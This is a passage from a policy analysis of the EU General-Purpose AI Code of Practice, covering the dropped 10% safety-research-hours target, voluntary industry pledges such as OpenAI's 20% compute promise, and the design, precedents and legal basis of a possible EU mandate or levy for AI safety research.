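The drafters asked the Commission to present a procedure for updating the Safety and Security chapter when it published the Code. They suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. Emergency changes would be possible only in very rare cases. On a two-year cycle, the first review would take place in the summer of 2027.

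In the meantime, the July 2025 text remains in use and the Commission adds guidance around it, such as its October 2026 report on Commitment 8. The Code allows for this because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Issuing guidance is quicker than redrafting the Code and involves fewer people, so outside researchers and civil society have less chance to object.

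Guidance works well for open terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", whose meaning can change as the science advances, but it cannot easily change a list or a number. The four risks that every signatory must assess, the EUR 1 million budget of the attackers in the Security Goal and the 30 business days for which a company may normally delay publication will stay the same until someone revises the Code. If cheap AI agents allow a small criminal group to do what once took ten professionals several months, the definition of the attacker will be out of date, though companies that rely on it may still be following the text.

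## The dropped research-hours target and the voluntary pledges

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, suggested that larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on "exploratory safety research". The drafters removed the figure three months later, and the final Code has no equivalent. Although the Code is voluntary, this proposal was the closest its drafters came to an investment mandate, a legal duty to spend a set amount or share of money, staff time or computing power on general safety research.

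Companies have also made promises outside the Code about safety research, but most contain no figures. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power.

### The 10% target

The second draft had three layers: broad commitments, more detailed measures, and "key performance indicators" for tracking some of the measures. The 10% figure was indicator 10.7.1. The drafters called it a "potential" indicator, described all the indicators as preliminary and asked for comments on them.

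The indicator belonged to Measure 10.7, under which signatories would do exploratory research or open-ended red teaming on their models with systemic risk, to find dangers that existing tests did not cover. In open-ended red teaming, testers attack a model without a fixed list of things to look for. The target was 10% for larger companies and 0% for small and medium-sized enterprises and for providers that released only open-source models.

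A company with 1,000 full-time researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year has 1.8 million research hours, so its target would be 180,000 hours, or 100 full-time posts. At $400,000 per person, the figure used earlier for compliance staff, these posts would cost $40 million a year before computing costs. The company could meet the target with a safety team of 100 people, or by having all 1,000 researchers spend half a day a week on safety research. A permanent team could pursue a difficult problem for years, while half a day a week mostly suits small projects.

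The draft did not define either part of the fraction. If "all research hours" also included 1,500 engineers who build and run experiments, the same company would need 250 posts instead of 100. If it included only the 400 scientists with "research" in their job titles, the company would need 40. The company could therefore change its target considerably by reclassifying its staff.

"Exploratory safety research" was just as open to interpretation. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but it is also ordinary product development. Routine pre-release tests would probably not count as exploratory, but the draft did not specify where routine testing ended. It also did not specify whether a company should measure its hours over a year or over the development of one model.

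The indicator counted only internal staff hours, so a company that gave $50 million to university laboratories would have got no credit for it. Computing power did not count either, although a team of 100 that waits weeks for processors may achieve less than a well-equipped team of 50.

The exemption for open-source providers did not depend on their size. A company with 1,000 researchers would have had a target of zero if it released only open models, and 100 posts once it released a closed one. Outsiders can study an open model more easily, which is some reason to expect less of its provider. But the provider cannot recall the model after release, so it has more reason to look for unknown dangers beforehand. Measure 10.7 still applied to these providers, so they would have had to do some exploratory work.

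Even for larger companies, the target would not quite have been an investment mandate. Measure 10.7 concerned work on a signatory's own models, and the indicator did not require publication, so a company could have met it with 100 people whose findings it never shared outside the company.

### Targets for testing and sharing

Two other indicators concerned elicitation (bringing out a model's full abilities). For the most severe risks, signatories would roughly match the elicitation effort on their leading non-safety research projects. The indicators set the target for evaluations of the highest risk tiers at 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest internal non-safety project, and at 33% for lower tiers.

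The comparison made sense because a company may assign hundreds of engineers to improve its model's programming, then give two people a week to test whether it can hack. The test would probably underestimate the model's hacking ability because less effort had gone into bringing it out.

But it was unclear how to calculate the target. The indicator referred to the "average percentage" for the evaluations used as evidence, which could apply to all of them together or to each one. If the company's largest non-safety project took 100,000 engineering hours, the target for the highest tiers would be either 75,000 hours in total or 75,000 hours per evaluation. With ten evaluations, the second reading would require 750,000 hours, 7.5 times as many as the largest project, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

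Under Measure 10.8, signatories would make the best methods of gathering evidence about risks widely accessible and strive to make their evaluation tools available to other developers and outside evaluators. Larger companies had targets of sharing guidance with ten relevant parties and three new evaluation tools with at least five other providers or evaluators. The draft did not set a period for meeting these targets or define a tool, so a company could have met the tool target by dividing one program into three.

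The drafters anticipated that sharing takes time away from research. Signatories would ensure that sharing did not reduce their capacity for safety research, and would consider assigning extra engineers and support staff so that existing safety researchers' workload stayed the same. If signatories shared tools through an industry association, the association could not exclude potential competitors.

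Under Measure 10.2, larger companies would also strive to improve on publicly available evaluation methods, while small ones could focus on using existing methods. The draft had no indicator for such improvements. The measure's two indicators tracked the share of a company's evaluations that were state of the art, with targets of 80% for the highest risk tier and 50% for lower tiers, so a company could have met both targets by adopting methods developed by others.

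### Objections and the March 2025 draft

An industry paper in Germany's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to committing companies to a specific percentage of engineering hours. It argued that this could lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage new techniques, including tools that automate red teaming. It called for outcome-based measures, which would leave companies free to choose their methods.

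There is a strong objection to setting the elicitation targets in hours. If engineers write a program that does a month of manual testing overnight, the tests improve, but the company records fewer hours and moves further from its target. Hours also become a poorer measure of research as AI agents do more of it, since a researcher who supervises fifty agents records the same hours as one who works alone.

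The proposed alternative also has a weakness. A regulator can count research hours, but nobody can directly check the outcome that matters, which is whether the tests found every dangerous capability. A missed capability does not appear in the results.

The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, removed all the indicators. Its opening pages warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. In notes beside the measures, in the full text released by the European Commission, the drafters explained why they had dropped each number:

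- The research-hours target was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could satisfy the number without serving its purpose.
- Counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers, and would not have been sufficient anyway.
- The sharing targets were also open to gaming and "might have created perverse incentives". The drafters gave no example, but a company might have released three trivial tools to reach its total.

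The gaps described above support the first of these reasons. The drafters could have closed some of the gaps by defining research hours and requiring an audit, but this would have made the Code longer and more prescriptive, and companies were already complaining that it was too long and too prescriptive.

The drafters removed the number but strengthened the wording of the research duty. Under Measure II.4.9 of the third draft, signatories "shall advance the state of the art" in techniques for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. They would do so through open-ended red teaming and exploratory research, for example on better evaluation methods, on the quality of existing evaluations or to support forecasting.

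The duty applied only when exploratory work was necessary to assess or mitigate the risks of the company's own model effectively, and what it required depended on the company's size and the risk. A company could have argued that existing methods were good enough for its model, but this would have been difficult for a leading developer because the same measure described the state of the art in risk assessment as "under-developed".

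The sharing duty also became firmer. Larger signatories "shall share" tools and best practices for evaluation and risk management, again when necessary to address their own models' risks. The draft suggested publishing source code, or using secure channels for sensitive material. Small companies would make their best efforts to use what the larger ones shared.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the draft, nevertheless called the draft's treatment of evaluation data "a disappointing shift". It argued that openly sharing results and data was indispensable for improving safety across the field, particularly for risks on which scientists had not reached a consensus.

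The complaint is fair about the third draft's tone, but the larger loss came in July. The second draft had said that companies might share some evaluation data where appropriate, while the third mainly listed data they must not share, and the drafters commented that sharing it was often disadvantageous. But the second draft had not required companies to share data either, and the drafters warned in both versions that a criminal could use a published test set to train a dangerous model. For tools and methods, the third draft required more of large companies than the second had.

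### What remained in the final Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final Safety and Security chapter, kept parts of each idea.

| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 10% of research hours at larger companies | Duty to advance the state of the art, when necessary for the model's risks | Open-ended testing of the model (Measure 3.2) |
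| Elicitation | 75% or 33% of the engineering hours of the largest non-safety project | State-of-the-art elicitation, with no target for hours | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches likely attackers (Appendix 3.2), with adequate staff and budgets (Appendix 3.4) |
| Sharing tools | Three tools, each shared with at least five others | Duty to share, when necessary for the model's risks | Recognition that sharing has advantages (recital (e)) |
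| Improving public methods | Larger companies strive to do so | Better evaluation methods as an example of exploratory research | Encouragement only (recital (f)) |

Dropping the research-hours target weakened elicitation the least. The 75% target compared safety work with a company's product work, which has no fixed relation to danger. If the largest project was small, 75% of it might be too little. The final Code instead compares the company's testers with the criminals or other attackers in its risk scenarios, which is more closely related to the danger. This comparison is harder to verify because someone must judge how skilled those attackers are.

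The requirements for exploratory research and sharing were weakened more. Open-ended testing can reveal unexpected behaviour, but it concerns the signatory's own model and need not produce a better method. The duty to share became a mild suggestion in recital (e). Measure 5.1 lists offering tools to others as one possible safeguard, but a signatory may choose different ones, so it can keep all its evaluation tools to itself.

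The final chapter does not explain these changes, but one likely reason is the legal basis. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to address the risks of their own models, and the industry paper on the second draft had already argued that several of the draft's commitments went beyond the Act. A duty to advance the whole field would have been among the easiest to challenge on that ground.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

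In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 8 calls for developers to prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks. Organisations commit to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on AI safety, security and trustworthiness.

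This goes further than the EU Code. It presents investment in research as a commitment, whereas recital (f) only encourages companies to advance the field. It also covers more subjects, including human rights, the protection of children and vulnerable groups, privacy, intellectual property and harmful bias. A company that studied only biological weapons and cyberattacks would neglect much of this list.

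The code contains similar promises elsewhere. Under action 1, organisations should try to advance research and investment in areas such as fairness and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). They should also set up or join mechanisms for developing shared standards and tools (action 4) and invest, as appropriate, in research on labelling AI-generated content (action 7).

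None of these actions specifies an amount, a deadline or a minimum effort. Under the code, companies should act in proportion to the risks, and it has no regulator or penalties. An AI company that does any safety research could say it was following action 8.

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they apply the code by answering the questionnaire in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the reports. One of the questionnaire's seven sections covers how an organisation advances research and investment in safety, security, fairness and related subjects, and whether it takes part in joint projects. The questionnaire has no questions about how much the organisation spends or how many people do the work.

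According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the participants (OECD, 2025), so most leading American developers described their safety research in answer to the same questions.

Even so, the answers are hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about specific models and ten combined the two. Several marked questions as not applicable, and others gave limited answers on research investment or technical safeguards that they considered outside their scope.

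Some of this variation reflects who took part. Telecommunications operators, IT service companies and three businesses with fewer than ten employees reported alongside the largest AI developers. A telecommunications operator that uses other companies' models has little reason to run an AI safety laboratory. Version 2.0 of the framework is open to an even wider range of organisations, so an average across all reports will be less informative about the companies that build the most advanced models.

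The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early review of the first 19 reports, concluded that organisations were "increasingly investing" in research on safety, fairness and interpretability. It mentioned internal safety laboratories, open-source tools and work with universities and civil society. These examples show that organisations do such research but don't establish an increase, because this was the first round of reports and the review gave no earlier figures.

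This evidence does not show whether a company has kept its promise under action 8. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of the information in the reports, which would help check factual claims such as the existence of a safety laboratory. It would not show whether the laboratory was large enough, because the code sets no standard for that. The OECD's next review will draw on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

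### The White House, Seoul and AI Pact pledges

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. More companies joined later. Like the Hiroshima code, the commitments did not specify how much research companies would do.

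Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 of these companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies averaged about half the available points overall and 17% for protecting model weights. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so a secretive company could score badly despite doing good work. Companies could also score well on research by publishing papers, regardless of how much of their budget went to that research.

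At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, to assign sufficient resources to this work, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. They also agreed to prioritise research on societal risks.

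The promise to publish frameworks was the easiest of these to check. The twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study mostly scored poorly, but outsiders could read each one and compare it with what the company had promised. They had no similar way to judge whether a company was investing enough in research.

The European Commission's AI Pact instead encourages companies to prepare for the AI Act before its rules apply to them. More than 100 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed its first pledges in September 2024. The three core pledges, which a company could keep without doing any safety research, were to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk under the Act, and teach staff about AI. Some companies also made pledges on matters such as human oversight and the labelling of deepfakes.

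### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Unlike the pledges above, this one had a number, a purpose and a period, but it left open what share of OpenAI's total computing power Superalignment would receive over the four years, and when. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have promised Superalignment 20 units over four years. If the company then used 1,000 units in that time, it could keep its promise by giving Superalignment 2% of the total. It could also supply five units a year, or provide most of the 20 in the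 fourth year.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This was more generous in one respect, because a share of current resources grows with the company. In the example, it could mean 200 units instead of 20. But "safety efforts" covers much more than research on controlling superhuman AI, and could include filters for harmful requests or routine tests before a release. OpenAI could therefore come closer to 20% by counting work it was already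 doing.

The reports from 2024 are good evidence that the Superalignment team did not receive the computing power it had expected. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI has kept the broader version of the pledge unless they know its total computing power and which work it counts as safety. The pledge's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

### How much companies spend on safety research

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on this question is mostly descriptive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research". Its expert panel, which graded leading companies in December, gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These grades show how the experts compared the companies, but not what percentage of its staff, money or computing power each company devotes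 to safety research.

The OECD's material has the same limitation. Companies answer its questionnaire by describing their own projects and partnerships, and they have an incentive to describe their safety work generously. Their answers are most reliable as evidence that a particular laboratory, tool or partnership exists.

Even an honestly reported percentage would mean little without a definition. A hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers and 100 work full time on safety research. It spends $10 billion a year, half of it on computing power for research. The safety researchers use 3% of that computing power and are paid $40 million in total.

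| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| All staff | 100 of 5,000 | 2% |
| Research computing power | $150 million of $5 billion | 3% |
| Total spending | $190 million of $10 billion | 1.9% |

The company would have met the target in the second draft exactly while spending less than 2% of its money on safety research. It could raise the figures further by widening the definition to include 400 people who moderate content, block abusive accounts and protect its networks. Safety would then account for 10% of its staff. These people do useful work, but most of it would not help explain why a model deceives its users.

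Published papers are another possible measure, since outsiders can count them. But a paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that took twenty people a year, and companies keep some of their work secret for security or commercial reasons. A company that published less out of greater caution about dangerous information would appear to have cut its research.

The AI Office has better information on part of the question, because each Model Report describes the resources used to evaluate that model. But if a company closed a laboratory working on longer-term safety problems and its evaluation teams kept their staff and processors, it would not have to mention the closure in that description.

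## Whether providers should be required to invest in safety research

A company could close its long-term safety research lab without breaching the Act or the Code, as long as it still evaluated and protected its own models. A requirement to invest in safety research would make that harder. How well the requirement worked would depend on how the law set the amount, which research counted, who did the research and who checked compliance.

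### The design of a mandate

The hypothetical company in the previous section spends $10 billion a year, including $5 billion on computing power for research. If its 1,000 researchers cost $400,000 each, its research budget is $5.4 billion. It spends $190 million of this, or 3.5%, on safety research.

A mandate could require providers to devote a set share of their research budget, computing power or staff hours to safety research. A budget share covers every kind of work, but the company decides which costs to call research. Computing power is easier to measure, because data centres can record which jobs run on which chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that computing power also cost more than salaries and all other spending combined at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

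A target for computing power would favour safety research that uses a lot of it. A provider could meet the target by running automated attacks on its models all year, while spending nothing on interviews with people rejected by a hiring tool. If the mandate is meant to serve the Act's aims on fundamental rights, requiring a share of the budget is the better choice.

A requirement to invest in safety research would need accounting rules, whichever base the law used to calculate the amount. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the costs and computing power that a project uses, while allowing some practical approximations. Without such rules, a company could assign shared costs, such as a data centre, to whichever category suited it.

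The law would also have to exclude work that Article 55 already requires, such as routine tests before a release. Otherwise, a company could meet much of the target by complying with existing law. The law could count only research that addresses a problem other developers share and whose results they can use.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an audit of computing power could work. The company would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the result.

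In their example, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capability research and 4% to other research. They estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could exceed the entire 4% share. Such an audit could expose a company that devoted almost no computing power to safety research when the law required 25%, but it could not reliably distinguish 8% from 10%.

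### An in-house target and a levy compared

Suppose the law required the hypothetical company to spend 10% of its research budget on general safety research. The company would have to spend $540 million, which is $350 million more than it spends now. Alternatively, the law could require it to pay a levy of 6.5% of its research budget, also about $350 million, into a public fund that awards grants.

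| | 10% spent in-house | 6.5% levy for a public fund |
|---|---|---|
| New cost per year | $350 million | About $350 million |
| Who chooses the projects | The company | An independent panel |
| Access to the company's models | Full | Whatever the company allows |
| Saving if the company relabels $350 million of product work as safety research | $350 million | None |
| Saving if the company moves $1 billion out of its research budget | $100 million | $65 million |
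| Who can use the results | The company, unless the law requires publication | Everyone, if the grants require publication |

The in-house target is much easier to evade than the levy. The company could avoid all the new spending by relabelling 7% of its research computing power as safety research. Relabelling would gain it nothing under the levy, although it could still try to make its research budget look smaller.

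The levy has other weaknesses. A company that paid it might cut its own safety research. If it dropped all $190 million, the levy would add only $160 million to the field. Grant holders would also lack the access to advanced models that company researchers have, and some problems, such as how models recognize that they are being tested, are hard to study without it. The law could reduce this problem by letting companies pay part of the levy in computing power and model access.

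The fund might also struggle to spend the money well. Eight companies of this size would pay $2.8 billion a year. If half went on researchers at $400,000 each, the fund would have to hire 3,500 people, and it might take them from the companies' own safety teams. A levy would therefore have to start low and rise as universities and nonprofits trained more people.

### Staff hours and AI agents

The Code's second draft measured safety research in staff hours, a measure that excludes the AI agents now doing much of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, according to company figures in Fortune (2026).

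At that ratio, the hypothetical company's 1,000 researchers would direct 3,100 agent-workdays each day. Its 100 safety researchers make up 10% of the research staff. If they received 3% of the agents' effort, the same as their share of computing power, safety would account for 193 of the 4,100 combined human and agent workdays, or 4.7%, even though the company would meet a 10% target for staff hours.

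Counting agent-workdays would create a new measurement problem, because an agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

Spending on agents is easier to compare and is growing fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values agent use at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' use is worth up to $23,000 a day. Over 230 working days, that would come to $5.3 million, about thirteen times the salary assumed here. A mandate would include this spending if it counted money, but not if it counted staff hours.

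### The case for a mandate

Economists usually justify public support for research by pointing out that other people benefit from it without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety research, which has high upfront costs and produces knowledge that others can use. For example, a reliable way to detect deception might cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five companies. It would be worth $100 million in total, but no company would develop it alone, because the developer would lose $30 million while its rivals paid nothing.

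Companies have some private reasons to pay for safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic, which he leads, can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt its published safety methods and copy its practices to attract staff. He says thousands of candidates have gone through Anthropic's recruitment and many joined because of a responsible practice. This incentive is plausible, but it is stronger for visible practices that job candidates and customers care about than for slow research that may fail.

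Amodei also accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom. A company that moves 5% of its computing power from capabilities to safety may release its next model later than a rival that does not. If the law required every provider in the EU market to make the same change, none would fall behind the others because of it. The requirement would not cover companies that stay out of the EU, so they would keep their advantage.

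A mandate could also strengthen the existing rules, because the state-of-the-art standard rises only when someone publishes better methods. If every company waits for the others to publish them, they can all comply using tests that miss the same dangers.

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). The paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, so that this funding is comparable to funding for capabilities. It cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

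One third of the hypothetical company's research budget would be $1.8 billion, more than nine times what it spends now. However, Bengio and colleagues define the subject broadly, to include robustness, interpretability, bias, dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse, so more of the company's existing work might count. They also did not propose making the share a legal requirement, and did not derive it from an estimate of how much research the field needs. The one-third figure is therefore better evidence of how seriously leading scientists take the shortage than of what share a law should require.

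More recent proposals set requirements in terms of computing power, as part of plans to slow AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government could require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. If the hypothetical company spent $3 billion on computing power to serve customers, its total would be $8 billion. It would then have to raise safety computing from $150 million to $2 billion and cut most of its other research. The plan would therefore mainly limit capability research, and its developers say it took less than a week's work.

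Others would link the duty to what models can do. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes devoting 25% of compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes on safety, which has little to do with how much AI safety research is needed. The think tank IFP would give companies incentives to move resources into safety research or new applications if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, but sets no fixed share.

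*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the effects of shifting computing power to safety research. In the model, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If the company doubled the safety share to 10% by taking five percentage points from capability research rather than from customers, progress at a given date and level of capability would run at √(45/50), or about 95%, of its previous speed.

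Taking the computing power from customers would not change the pace of research. If customers gave up services worth about two months of normal use, and the company did more of the safety research early, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 51%. In a less dangerous scenario, it would fall from 25% to 14%. Both starting probabilities and the rate at which research makes AI safer are assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, calls this rate a number "that nobody knows". The model is a good argument that a mandate could be worthwhile, but it cannot establish that it would be.

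### Objections and replies

Critics of a mandate can object that companies would relabel existing work as safety research, as the drafters of the Code feared when they dropped the 10% target. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the main ways to cheat an audit and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check whether the company published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, and companies would have little reason to pass off secret product research as safety work.

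Requiring providers to publish their safety research would expose the worst abuses of an investment requirement to rivals and outside researchers, who are better placed than a regulator to recognise them. It would not guarantee useful research, since a company could publish a lot of trivial work. Publication would also be dangerous for some subjects, such as biological weapons, so the rule would need wide exceptions for them.

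A related objection is that safety research can make models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, helped researchers control the models' behaviour and also made chatbots commercially attractive. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That rule suits a plan to slow development, but it would exclude some of the most useful safety work from a mandate. A looser rule would let companies meet the mandate with research they wanted to do anyway.

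This objection is serious because Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside in the cases tested, unless the research also advances capabilities. A law could give partial credit for mixed projects, but someone would have to decide the percentage. A levy avoids most of these decisions because the company owes the same amount however it labels its own projects. The fund would still need to consider whether a grant might speed up dangerous capabilities.

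A fixed share can also become too high or too low as circumstances change. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to control advanced models, a 10% target might waste money. If AI agents took over most research, the same target could be far too low. Linking the share to capabilities, as ptd suggests, would only partly solve this, because a more capable model is not always harder to make safe. It would be better for the mandate to expire after perhaps four years unless the legislature renews it on the basis of published results.

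Smaller companies would pay less under a percentage rule, but some of their costs would not shrink in proportion. If an audit cost $2 million, it would use 2% of a start-up's $100 million research budget and less than 0.04% of the hypothetical company's. The start-up's 10% target would be $10 million, enough for 25 researchers but little computing power. The legislature could exempt such companies, as the second draft did, or let them pay into a common fund instead of building their own research teams.

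The industry's most important argument is that rules on outcomes, such as the Code's bar on releasing models with unacceptable risks (Measure 4.2), already create the right incentive. Amodei's outline for US legislation takes a similar approach, with risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. It does not require companies to devote a share of their resources to safety research. Bengio and colleagues also see liability for foreseeable harm as an incentive to invest in safety.

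This argument works well for problems in a company's own model that it can solve at reasonable cost. It works less well for general research, because the company pays the full cost of a method that its rivals can also use. The company may also be able to widen its safety margin instead of developing a missing method. Stricter enforcement of Measure 4.2 would give companies more reason to fund research and should come before a mandate, but it would not remove the free-rider problem.

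### Precedents in other industries

Since 2007, EU law has required companies seeking approval for a new medicine to study it in children under a plan agreed with the European Medicines Agency, unless the Agency waives or postpones the studies. Before then, doctors often had to give children medicines tested only on adults. Companies that carry out the studies can receive six more months of patent-style protection in return.

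The EU's Paediatric Regulation requires companies to study whether their new medicines work safely in children. In its 2017 review of the regulation's first ten years, the European Commission counted more than 260 new medicines and new uses of medicines for children. But companies had completed only about 130 of roughly 1,000 agreed research plans by the end of 2016. Progress tended to follow the market for adult medicines, so diseases that affect only children received less attention. A similar duty for AI providers might produce more research on the risks of profitable products while neglecting problems of less commercial interest.

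The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to provide safety data on substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline in 2018. That year, the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three quarters of the files it checked in detail. The agency tends to select files that look deficient, so the proportion across all files was probably lower. The result is still a reason not to judge a mandate by the number of reports companies submit.

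REACH also offers a partial answer to free-riding. Companies that register the same substance must share data from tests on vertebrate animals and divide the cost fairly. AI companies could share the cost of a common evaluation in the same way. The comparison fails for more exploratory work. A regulator can require toxicity tests because laboratories have standard methods for them, but it cannot require companies to discover the new methods that much AI safety research is still looking for.

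The EU has recently gone further in climate policy. Article 23 of the Net-Zero Industry Act requires 44 oil and gas producers to provide capacity to store 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. Ardiff and Sundvor explain that the law divides the target among the producers according to their past production. Companies can build the storage themselves, work together or pay someone else to do it. The EU chose these companies because they have the geological expertise, data and infrastructure.

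There is a similar argument for a duty on AI providers, which have the most advanced models, the computing power and many of the best researchers. But early results from the storage law are modest. According to the law firm Thommessen, the Commission reported in May 2026 that companies' plans from June 2025 added up to at most 29 million tonnes. That is 58% of the target, and some planned projects may fail. The Commission can measure this shortfall in tonnes, but it would have no comparable unit for progress on detecting deception.

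The oil and gas producers' association supported the storage duty in 2023 and called it "crucial". In 2025, after the Commission had named the companies and set their shares, several of the association's members sued. Its European branch, IOGP Europe (2025), called the duty an "unprecedented investment obligation under EU law". AI companies that support safety research in general may likewise object once a law requires them to pay a specific amount.

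EU law on streaming services comes closer to a duty to spend. It allows member states to make these services invest in European films and series or contribute to a national fund, based on their revenue in that country. France requires the main subscription services to invest at least 20% of their French revenue. For AI providers, the equivalent of direct investment would be an in-house spending target, and the equivalent of the fund contribution would be a levy. But the streaming rules are meant to increase European production, so spending is a reasonable measure of their success, whereas spending on AI safety matters only if it leads to safer models.

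### The legal route

The EU would have to amend the AI Act to require providers to invest in safety research. The other available instruments can clarify or support existing duties but cannot create one this large.

| Instrument | Could it impose an investment mandate? |
|---|---|
| Revised Code | Only as a commitment by companies that choose to sign |
| Commission guidelines | No, because they interpret existing duties |
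| Harmonised standard | No, because companies can show compliance in other ways |
| Delegated act | No, because the Commission may update thresholds and annexes but not add an essential duty |
| Amendment by the Parliament and the Council | Yes, if it respects the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights |

Delegated acts are binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. Under the EU treaties, they can change only "non-essential" parts of that law. The AI Act lets the Commission use them to update details such as the compute threshold and the contents of technical documentation. A duty to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research would go well beyond details of this kind.

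An amendment would need a legal basis, most likely Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which is the main basis of the AI Act. Under that article, the amendment would have to genuinely improve the working of the single market, so a general wish for safer AI would not be enough. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because this legal basis did not support it. The Commission would have a stronger case if member states were planning different research duties, or if the AI Office could not apply Article 55 of the Act consistently because it lacked reliable tests.

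The second argument supports a narrower mandate. Research on common evaluation methods would help the AI Office apply the same rules to every company, which is closely connected to the single market. Research on the long-term control of superhuman AI could be just as valuable, but its connection to the single market would be harder to prove.

A levy faces another obstacle, because Article 114 excludes "fiscal provisions". If the levy counted as a tax, it would probably need the unanimous agreement of member states. The Digital Services Act already charges very large platforms a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, but that money pays for supervising them. A similar fee could fund the AI Office's evaluations, whereas a fee that funded research across the whole field would look much more like a tax.

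The dispute over carbon storage may clarify how far the EU can go in requiring companies to invest. Twelve groups of companies, which together account for more than 65% of the storage target, have brought 15 cases. In one, according to a notice on EUR-Lex, two ExxonMobil companies argue that Article 23 has no valid basis in Article 114 and conflicts with the Charter.

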